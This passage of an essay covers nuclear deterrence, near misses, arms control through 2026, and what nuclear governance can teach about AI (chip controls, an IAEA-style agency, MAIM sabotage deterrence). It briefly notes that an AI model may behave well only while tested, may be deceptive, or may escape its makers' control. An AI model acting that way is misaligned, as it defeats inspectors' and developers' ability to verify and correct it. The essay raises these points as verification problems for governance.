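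Deterrence also cannot easily explain why the United States used no nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, where its opponents had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral taboo had developed against using nuclear weapons, so that leaders came to see their use as unthinkable rather than merely unwise. Some of the best evidence comes from people who disliked the taboo. According to the minutes of a White House meeting in March 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo "would have to be destroyed". Fear of the Soviet Union, which was allied with America's opponents in both wars, may also have held the United States back.

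The taboo may be weaker among the public than Tannenwald's account suggests. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and spare 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 percent said they would approve of the strike. But presidents, who would have to give the order, have been more reluctant than the people surveyed.

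Another political scientist, John Mueller, thinks nuclear weapons made little difference because the memory of the Second World War was enough to deter the great powers from fighting another one. Treaties probably helped, but most of them came after the worst crises. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the year before.

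Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, adds luck to the list. He uses the word for crises in which the people in charge did not control what happened, or their controls failed, but no bomb went off. He argues that officials and scholars then credit the outcome to good management, which makes them overconfident about the next crisis.

These explanations can all be partly true, but only deterrence and mutually beneficial treaties support the self-interest argument. If leaders held back because they thought nuclear weapons were wrong, something besides self-interest restrained them, and if they avoided war by luck, their incentives were not enough.

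### The submarine and the satellite

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers located a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped small practice depth charges to make it surface. They didn't know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead of roughly ten kilotons. The submarine's batteries were almost flat, it had lost contact with Moscow, and the temperature on board was above 45 degrees Celsius. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might already have started and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. After talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be on board, Savitsky calmed down and B-59 surfaced.

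Orlov's account, which appeared forty years after the event, does not describe the vote in the popular version of the story, in which three officers had to agree to fire and only Arkhipov refused. Other officers from the same mission doubted that Savitsky gave the order at all. In 1997, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired past it. He thought the captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived to fight. Even if the submarine had fired a nuclear torpedo, a general nuclear war might not have followed.

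The second incident happened on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre outside Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Ground radar never confirmed the launches. Investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

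Petrov, who is often said to have saved the world, had no power to launch anything. His report would have gone to senior officers and then to the Soviet leadership. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a launch would have required confirmation from several systems, and radar would have contradicted the satellites. The Russian government had a reputation to protect, and officials who had just received a confirmed warning would have had only minutes to think. Still, Petrov's report would have had to pass more checks to start a nuclear war than Savitsky would have had to pass to fire his torpedo.

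That difference affects how frightening each story should be. If three independent checks remained after Petrov, and each would have caught nine false alarms out of ten, passing the warning on would have led to a launch one time in 1,000. If each of the three would have caught only half, because everyone in Moscow was expecting an attack, the chance would have been one in eight.

The wish to live was not the main safeguard in either case. By Orlov's account, Savitsky expected to die and wanted to take the enemy with him. Petrov had to decide whether a warning was false, and wanting to survive doesn't help anyone do that.

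### What 81 quiet years can show

Suppose that the hazard rate of nuclear war, λ, has been constant since 1945. The chance of getting through 81 years without one is then

e^(−81λ).

At a rate of 1 percent a year this is about 44 percent, so someone who thought the danger was that high should not be at all surprised by what happened. To find which rates the record rules out at the 95 percent level, set the chance equal to 5 percent:

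e^(−81λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0/81, or about 3.7 percent a year.

By itself, the record excludes only rates above that.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of a nuclear war in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 22% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 2% | 20% | 63% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 84% |

Joan Rohlfing, then president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, put the risk of a catastrophic nuclear event at half a percent a year in a talk that introduces her interview with Wiblin (2022). She put the risk over the remaining 79 years of the century at 40 percent by adding up the yearly risks, but compounding them gives about 33 percent. Her estimate is a personal judgement, but it is quite consistent with the absence of nuclear war since 1945.

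The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is some evidence of a lower annual risk. Someone in 1945 might have thought annual risks of nuclear war of 0.1, 1 and 3 percent equally likely. After 81 years without one, that person should give the lowest risk a probability of about 63 percent, the middle one 31 percent and the highest 6 percent. Their average estimate would fall from about 1.4 percent a year to 0.55 percent, which is a real improvement but still too high to consider the problem solved. The risk also surely hasn't been constant. It was greater in October 1962 than in 1995, so an average over the whole period is a poor guide to the next ten years.

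Survival is also harder to interpret as evidence if the disaster would leave nobody alive. Imagine 1,000 planets where the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 percent and 1,000 where it is 3 percent. After 81 years, about 922 of the safer planets and 85 of the more dangerous ones still have inhabitants. Historians on all of these planets look back on 81 years without extinction, whatever the risk was, because the other planets have no historians left. So they can't treat their own survival like the result of an ordinary experiment, where they could have observed either outcome.

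Philosophers disagree about what the historians should conclude. Some think each historian can reason that most surviving planets are safe, so there is about a 91 percent chance that their own is. Others think the historians should keep their initial estimate of 50 percent, because survivors always find that they have survived.

The problem is smaller for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to record them. If the superpowers had fought in 1983, millions or billions of survivors would know it. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore fairly ordinary evidence about wars that most people would survive, but much more doubtful as evidence about anything that would kill everyone.

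Near misses can also be used to estimate the danger. If ten incidents had each had a 5 percent chance of ending in war, the chance of escaping all ten would have been 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. But historians don't know how many such incidents there were, since governments keep them secret, and the arguments about B-59 and Petrov show that the probability of war is hard to estimate even for the famous ones.

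### Fewer wars, and a worse one

Deterrence may do more harm than good even if optimists are right that it prevents wars between great powers. It replaces fairly frequent wars with a rare one that would be far more destructive, and no deterrent can be expected to work forever.

Some invented numbers illustrate why leaders might accept the bargain anyway. Suppose that a great-power war would break out about once in 50 years without nuclear weapons and kill 50 million people, but about once in 500 years with them and kill 2 billion. For a president who serves eight years, deterrence reduces the chance of such a war from about 15 percent to under 2 percent. But average deaths rise from 1 million a year to 4 million. Many of the dead would be foreigners who starved after the harvests failed, and many would belong to generations not yet born, so much of the harm is an externality. Every later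 president has the same reasons to accept the bargain, until the war happens. With these numbers, there is an 85 percent chance of going 81 years without such a war, so even a bad bargain of this kind would usually produce a record like the one since 1945.

Voters don't push leaders to reconsider. Surveys during the Cold War and since have found that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few name it among their country's most important problems. In 1986, Howard Schuman and colleagues found that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about, while they saw unemployment as a current problem.

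Timing makes the weapons even harder to give up. The technology scholar David Collingridge pointed out that people can change a new technology most easily when they know least about its effects. In 1946 there were only a few bombs, but officials disagreed about how dangerous they were, and the Baruch Plan failed. Hydrogen bombs later settled that disagreement, but by then alliances, factories and military careers depended on nuclear weapons, and each government could point to a rival that had them.

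This argument assumes that deterrence prevents great wars. If Mueller is right that it doesn't, nuclear weapons have been even less worth the risk, but leaders who saw this would have less reason to keep them. The lock-in is also incomplete, since South Africa gave up its weapons and other countries have scrapped warheads. But most of the scrapped warheads were surplus, and no country has yet given up a working arsenal of its own while it still faced a nuclear-armed enemy.

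### Whether a nuclear war could cause extinction

If nuclear war could not end the species, then the last eighty years show how people behave when threatened by a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. Most of the danger to people far from the targets comes from soot. Burning cities might lift enough of it into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, which is called nuclear winter. A 2022 study of global food supplies estimated that a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes of soot could starve more than 5 billion people.

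Scientists disagree widely about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. Two sets of estimates, adjusted to the same explosive power, differ by a factor of almost 70. The famine study also assumed that farmers would not switch to hardier crops, though some surely would.

Even a famine on that scale would leave billions of people alive. Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had worked on models of nuclear winter, guessed that a war producing 150 million tonnes of soot would have between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. One calculation arrives at a far lower yearly risk by multiplying three numbers:

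1.31% × 4.22% × 1/1,000,000 = about 1 in 2 billion.

The first is the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in a given year, the second is the chance that the war then grows large enough to leave too little food for everyone, and the third is the chance that the shortage kills the whole species. The calculation averages this result with an even lower estimate based on past wars, which brings the risk down to about 1 in 170 billion a year.

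The first two numbers come from forecasts and climate studies, but the one in a million is based on how long a typical mammal species lasts, about a million years. That is very weak evidence of how people would cope with a nuclear winter, so the final figure is much less exact than it looks. At the other extreme, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century. His figure is more than a million times higher, partly because it includes a collapse from which survivors never recover. Rohlfing thinks nobody can be confident either way, since no government has seriously studied what would happen if power, water, trade and government all failed at once.

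Both sides can agree on the middle position in Carl Shulman's *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"* (2020). Shulman thought it very unlikely that present arsenals could directly kill everyone, but warned that future ones might be much larger. At the peak of the Cold War, the United States spent about a tenth of its GDP on its armed forces, roughly three times its share in 2020. If the United States and China both spent a tenth of GDP on their armed forces and put half the money into nuclear forces, each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles, with several warheads on each. Over a decade or so, this could add up to millions of warheads. In an all-out war, governments might also release engineered germs or send drones to hunt survivors.

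This makes nuclear history less reassuring about the risk of extinction than it first appears. A danger short of extinction was enough to make leaders fear for their cities, their countries and themselves, and that fear may be why they held back. But some of them could have expected to survive in a bunker, and they still built weapons whose full effects nobody had worked out.

### The record up to December 2026

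Several of the trends that encouraged optimists have now stopped or reversed. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 during 2025. The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years.

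New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026, leaving them without any such limit for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Talks on a replacement had still not begun at the end of September. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) attributes the remark in its title to the Kremlin's spokesman.

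China has long refused to join such talks because its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI estimates that it has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country. It has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos in the north. By 2030 it could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States, though even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of either country's stockpile. American officials who want more weapons cite China's build-up as a reason. France announced in March that it would also enlarge its arsenal.

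Restraint on testing has lasted longer. The United States, Russia and China have announced no nuclear explosion since the 1990s, even though the treaty that would ban all tests has never come into force. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) found it unclear whether he meant explosions or only missile flights. Specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) thought explosive tests would harm the United States, because other countries would test too and could catch up with what Americans already know. Self-interest therefore favours restraint in this case, at least for the country that is ahead.

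But that restraint depends on everyone else's. In November 2026 a Russian envoy said that Moscow was keeping to its moratorium but would respond if the United States resumed testing, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026). The United States suspects China of testing in secret. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment, conducted with ordinary explosives, that should make such tests easier to detect.

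The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence about Iran. The United States insisted that the document say Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the conference, called a third failure "disastrous". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The treaty remains in force, and Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three conferences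 broke down over a single regional dispute. The failures therefore don't show that countries want to leave the treaty, though they do make the promise of disarmament harder to believe.

On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had in 1985 (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). The three leaders promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no date and agreed to no cuts. "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up," Trump told the other two (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). On the same day in Vienna, Germany and three nuclear-armed countries, the United States, Britain and France, pressed Iran to let inspectors back into its nuclear sites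 and accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Iran's case shows how badly inspections can go wrong once the inspected country fears an attack. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of 13 June, and the United States joined later. More strikes hit nuclear sites in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In November the agency still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which cites a confidential report. The agency also couldn't verify what had happened to Iran's stock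 of uranium enriched almost to weapons grade.

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it could not discuss new inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran also worried that information from inspections might leak. It may have other reasons to keep inspectors out, such as wanting to hide what it still has. But Soviet leaders in 1946 also had grounds to fear that inspections would help an attacker. Other governments can compare Iran with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has perhaps 60 warheads by SIPRI's estimate, and has not had its nuclear sites bombed.

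## Nuclear governance as a model or a contrast for other technologies

Many people would like an agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, even though that agency has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need such an agency for superintelligence eventually. In September 2026 a candidate for secretary-general of the United Nations called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). That month Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the agency that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, made a similar case in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They wrote that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious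 diseases.

All of them were using the nuclear analogy, which means drawing lessons from nuclear history or institutions for governing another technology.

### What an analogy can do

To find out what scholars have learned from the analogy, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that were mainly about AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. A work counted only if it examined a nuclear case or theory in some depth and recommended something for AI. The 43 works that qualified deal with four problems:

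- how to govern a technology in its early, uncertain years, with cases such as Szilard's secrecy campaign and the Baruch Plan
- how rival states can stay safe from each other, with ideas from deterrence and arms races
- which international institutions or treaties to create, with the atomic agency as a favourite model
- how to regulate safety within one country, with lessons from nuclear power

The work on domestic safety is the most optimistic. The operator of a nuclear power plant, for example, has to show that the plant keeps certain risks below a fixed limit, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the plant is dangerous. Some scholars want to put the same burden of proof on AI developers.

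Critics reply that nuclear weapons and AI are too different to compare. A bomb is one kind of weapon, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, and private companies are building AI. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that much of the research doesn't depend on the two being closely similar.

People can use concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence and stability, to say exactly how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Nuclear history also provides warnings, and Ord drew one from the Soviet spying at Los Alamos. He thinks the key ideas in AI would leak even from a laboratory that well guarded. A developer hoping to use a secret lead for safety research just before the most powerful systems arrive would then have rivals close behind and little time for that research. The history also makes bold plans easier to discuss. The US government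 proposed international control of the world's uranium in 1946, so a similar proposal for AI chips isn't absurd.

The warnings seem the most reliable of these uses, because a single failure can show that something may go wrong, while it takes more than one success to show that an approach will work elsewhere. But Hatz's argument is a little too generous as a general defence of the analogy, because almost any comparison teaches something if discovering that it fails counts as a lesson. The method also favoured the analogy, since a scholar who thought nuclear history had nothing to offer would be unlikely to have written a work that qualified for inclusion.

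There is also only one nuclear history, so nobody can rerun 1946 with a fairer American offer to learn which of the causes of failure mattered. People can also choose the year that suits them. Comparing AI today with physics in 1939 draws attention to secrecy and warnings from scientists, while comparing it with 1968 draws attention to a treaty that two enemies wrote together. Hatz observes that early studies mostly covered the 1940s and later ones treaties and inspectors, and suspects that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can study it.

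### Three technologies compared

The differences matter here because they change how much people gain by controlling a technology and how likely they are to succeed.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Engineered pathogens | Effect on the incentive to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, mainly for training | Nothing comparable | Strengthens it most for nuclear weapons |
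| Civilian value | Large for reactors, almost none for bombs | Very large, in most industries | Large for the research, little for the germs | Weakens it most for AI |
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly companies | Government or university laboratories, perhaps small groups | Weakens it for AI and pathogens, which more people can build |
| Whether harm returns to the builder | Mainly if the enemy retaliates | Yes, if nobody can control the system | Often, if the germ is contagious | Strengthens it for AI and contagious germs, if the builder believes in the danger |
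| Ease of inspection | Fairly good at declared plants | Good for large data centres, poor for software | Poor | Strengthens it for nuclear weapons, weakens it for pathogens |
| Shocking demonstration first | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None | No large attack, though natural pandemics have killed millions | Strengthened it for nuclear weapons, but also showed what they could do for their owner |

Scarcity makes control more likely to work, and a government will pay more for control that is likely to work. AI models cost little to copy and share once somebody releases their weights. For this reason, Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI needs rules that can change at "software speed" and that traditional treaties may be too slow.

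A technology's civilian value affects how much a country gives up by accepting controls on it. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can keep its power stations, because most reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent or less, while a bomb typically uses about 90 percent. No similar line divides useful AI from dangerous AI. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank fix them or help a thief break in, so a government that banned the model would also deprive the bank of its help.

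The destruction of Hiroshima gave governments a shared idea of what they were trying to prevent. Several of the scholars Hatz reviewed think the lack of such agreement is a serious obstacle to governing AI. But Stalin fully committed to a Soviet bomb only after Hiroshima, and a frightening display of AI might also make rivals want the same power. A shock doesn't guarantee precautions, either. Despite the worldwide disaster of Covid-19, Congress declined to fund the pandemic programme Joe Biden's administration requested.

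In most rows of the comparison, nuclear weapons are easier to control than other technologies. The main exception is the row on harm to the technology's own builders, which is the harm the self-interest argument depends on.

### Whether the danger comes back to its maker

Shah used this difference in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts to explain why nuclear history shouldn't make people too gloomy about AI. The threat of nuclear war works because each side can hurt the other. Dropping a bomb on a foreign city does not in itself harm the country that drops it, and in 1945 nobody could retaliate against the United States. An AI system that its makers can't control would harm them whatever anyone else did. Shah expected this to make a race between the United States and China much less reckless, since extinction is worse than losing. He also doubted that either country could win outright, because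 he expected power to shift gradually.

An obvious objection is that governments kept accepting a risk of nuclear war for strategic reasons even after it became clear, by the mid-1960s, that a nuclear attack would destroy the attacker too. They might therefore accept a similar risk from AI.

Shah answered that the arsenals existed only because of the earlier period, when a country could hope to destroy its enemy and survive. If nuclear weapons had always destroyed their owner too, no one would have raced to build them. This is a good argument about how races begin, and it makes governments' decision to build the bomb weaker evidence than it seems that they will build an AI they know to be uncontrollable. The argument does less to show that they would stop once a race was under way.

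The argument also requires the makers to believe in the danger. People who build an AI that could kill them hope to control it, and a controlled AI could give them power over others, just as the first bombs did for their owners. A leader who thinks a 20 percent risk is only 1 percent will be much less afraid than the risk warrants.

The danger of nuclear weapons was much easier to recognize than the danger of AI. By 1962 both superpowers had exploded hydrogen bombs, so no general could doubt that one would destroy a city. No one can safely test an AI catastrophe, so developers have to recognize the danger from arguments and smaller failures. They can dismiss this evidence more easily when the system is worth billions of dollars.

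### An atomic agency for AI

The agency that Altman and his colleagues proposed would watch any project above a certain level of computing power or ability. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards and restrict how developers deployed and secured them. According to Hatz, other supporters want an agency that would also do technical research, promote safe uses and help countries cooperate.

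Most scholars who discuss this plan stress its limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) struggles to enforce its own rules. Software changes quickly and is harder to count than uranium, private companies develop much of it, and governments disagree about the danger. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, spoke against global control of AI in an interview with RIA Novosti in July 2026. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October that a similar agency for AI was unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control.

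The International Atomic Energy Agency also took a long time to build. Governments founded it twelve years after Hiroshima, and most of its inspection work began only in the 1970s, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If dangerous AI arrives within a few years, an AI agency that developed at that pace would be too late.

Another problem is that an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect everyone except the United States and China, which have the most powerful systems. The atomic agency has never had the power to count American or Russian warheads. The United States and China might readily agree to such an arrangement because it would restrict their competitors, but most of the danger would remain.

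The better precedent for inspecting the leaders is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. So American inspectors were stationed outside the factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and could X-ray what came out. According to Hatz, one scholar concludes from this treaty that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart before anyone tries to write a treaty about them.

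Unlike two missiles, which have different shapes, two AI models may differ only in the numbers they contain, and a model may behave well only during tests. According to Hatz's summary, the scholar Mauricio Baker is more hopeful and thinks governments could reduce the problem to a level they have already managed with nuclear weapons if they concentrate on chips and develop the inspection methods well before they need them.

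An agency could also help developers share safety methods, but this may be hard. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI developers would face the same difficulty. One company can tell another to keep its models off the internet during testing without revealing much, but a company that wants help finding out whether its best model is deceptive may have to let outsiders examine the model.

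### Chips as the new uranium

Because inspectors can count hardware more easily than software, many proposals treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarizes, argue that governments can control chips in ways they can't control data and algorithms, because chips are tangible and come from a highly concentrated supply chain. In one respect, chips are easier to control than uranium, which is found in many countries. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips.

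Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, often running for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so such a project is hard to hide. A government that controls the supply of chips can also limit who trains the largest models, much as a government that controls centrifuges can limit who enriches uranium.

The comparison between chips and nuclear material is weaker in other respects. Chips give off no radiation, so a warehouse full of them is harder to detect than a store of plutonium. Customers can also rent chips remotely, which they cannot do with uranium enrichment equipment. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies could rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should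 involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The amount of hardware that a given ability requires also keeps falling. The critical mass of uranium-235 is the same as it was in 1945, although better designs have allowed engineers to make bombs with less. But suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a certain ability halves every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take

100,000 / 2^10 = about 98 chips

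in ten years, even if the chips themselves didn't improve. Controls on chips would then delay the spread of that ability, but they couldn't prevent it for long.

The most serious difference is that people can copy a finished model. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material by checking

missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships out 60 and has 472 left, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is enough for a bomb. If a spy copies the weights of an AI model, the company still has its own copy, so the same calculation gives zero. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. If a company publishes the weights, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, anyone can get a copy without stealing it.

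Someone with a copy of an AI model can run it on a modest cluster, or sometimes a single server, even if training it took a giant data centre. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to this. Each additional bomb needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium. Chip controls still limit how many copies of a model a thief can run at once, which matters for a large cyberattack but much less for a terrorist who wants instructions for making one pathogen.

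Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would offer countries something in return for restraint. In Hatz's account, member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict supplies to countries that did not join.

The American controls on chips have so far offered China much less than that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200, the best Nvidia chip it may buy, because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. But if Chinese companies learn to make equally good chips, the United States will lose its main means of control and will have nothing to offer in a later deal. Many countries have also complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty divides the world into those who may have a powerful technology and those who may not,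 and any club of rich countries that decides who may have chips will face the same complaint.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapted mutual assured destruction to AI. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect states to spy on one another's AI projects. If one state seemed close to using superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing the data centres. Expecting such sabotage, each state would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think the leading powers are already in this situation.

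MAIM appeals to anyone who doubts the self-interest argument because it doesn't require leaders to believe that AI might kill them. A leader who thinks the system is perfectly safe would still hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on something a rival could wreck.

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to punish a country for using a weapon, whereas MAIM would stop it from finishing one. Carrying out a nuclear threat would be terrible, and if deterrence succeeds, nobody has to. Sabotage would harm the attacker much less, so the threat is easier to believe but also more likely to be carried out. Nuclear deterrence also depends on each side having weapons that can survive an attack, while MAIM depends on data centres being vulnerable to one.

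One objection concerns knowing when to act. Everyone can see a nuclear explosion, but a training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that will produce a better chatbot. Suppose a state would lose 30 points if its rival achieved dominance and 100 points in a war. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the rival's project is a bid for dominance, and a 60 percent chance that an attack would stop it. The expected gain from attacking is

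0.5 × 0.6 × 30 = 9 points,

so attacking makes sense only if the risk of starting a war is below 9 percent. If the state puts the chance of a bid for dominance at 10 percent, the limit falls to 1.8 percent. A quiet cyberattack might meet that condition. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons probably would not, and the rival knows it.

The record of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes is also discouraging. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and people into its secret programme. AI developers could respond to an attack by spreading their work over many sites or moving it underground. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons. An American threat to bomb data centres in a country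 with hundreds of nuclear weapons is therefore hard to believe.

MAIM also conflicts with keeping AI away from terrorists, which Hendrycks and his co-authors also want. A company that protects its weights against thieves will be harder for foreign governments to spy on and sabotage. The superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences, but it is hard to imagine a treaty in which companies commit to remaining vulnerable to hacking.

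Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest ways to reduce some of these dangers, such as telling rivals in advance what would provoke sabotage and building data centres far from cities. These measures would help most if the warning signs were clear. MAIM may well describe what frightened governments would do, and it could allow some time for negotiation, but it replaces the danger of a race with the danger of a war started by a misunderstanding.

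### A ban without inspectors

Outside the nuclear domain, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that compliance with a treaty depends heavily on what a country can gain by cheating and whether others will notice. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly violated it. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating may complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action against itself.

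The Soviet Union had helped to draft the convention, but in the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical business. The whole Soviet weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people living downwind. The government blamed the outbreak on bad meat. Other countries learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

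The Soviet biological weapons programme is poor evidence for the idea that people won't build something that could come back to hurt them. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he moved to the United States, said the Soviet military had kept tonnes of smallpox ready for use. Smallpox is highly contagious, and the Soviet Union itself had proposed the campaign to eradicate it, but its leaders presumably trusted their own vaccines. Alibek also recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. They weren't, but the convention gave neither side a way to prove that it was complying.

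Inspection might not have solved the problem. A laboratory that makes vaccines uses much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons, and a factory can destroy its cultures within hours. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence research. The convention still did some good. Hardly any government now defends such weapons openly, and a country that wants them has to hide the work. But it worked best on countries that already saw little use for the weapons.

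### A treaty that paid for itself

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, succeeded under much easier conditions. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. If the United States alone had cut its production of ozone-depleting chemicals, its benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. With a return that high, each of the fifty households on the lake would have replaced its septic tank out of self-interest.

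DuPont, the largest producer of the gases that damage the ozone layer, had opposed strict limits for years. In 1986 it began to support international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted members' trade in the gases with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose both suppliers and customers. Poor countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 rich countries paid them to switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

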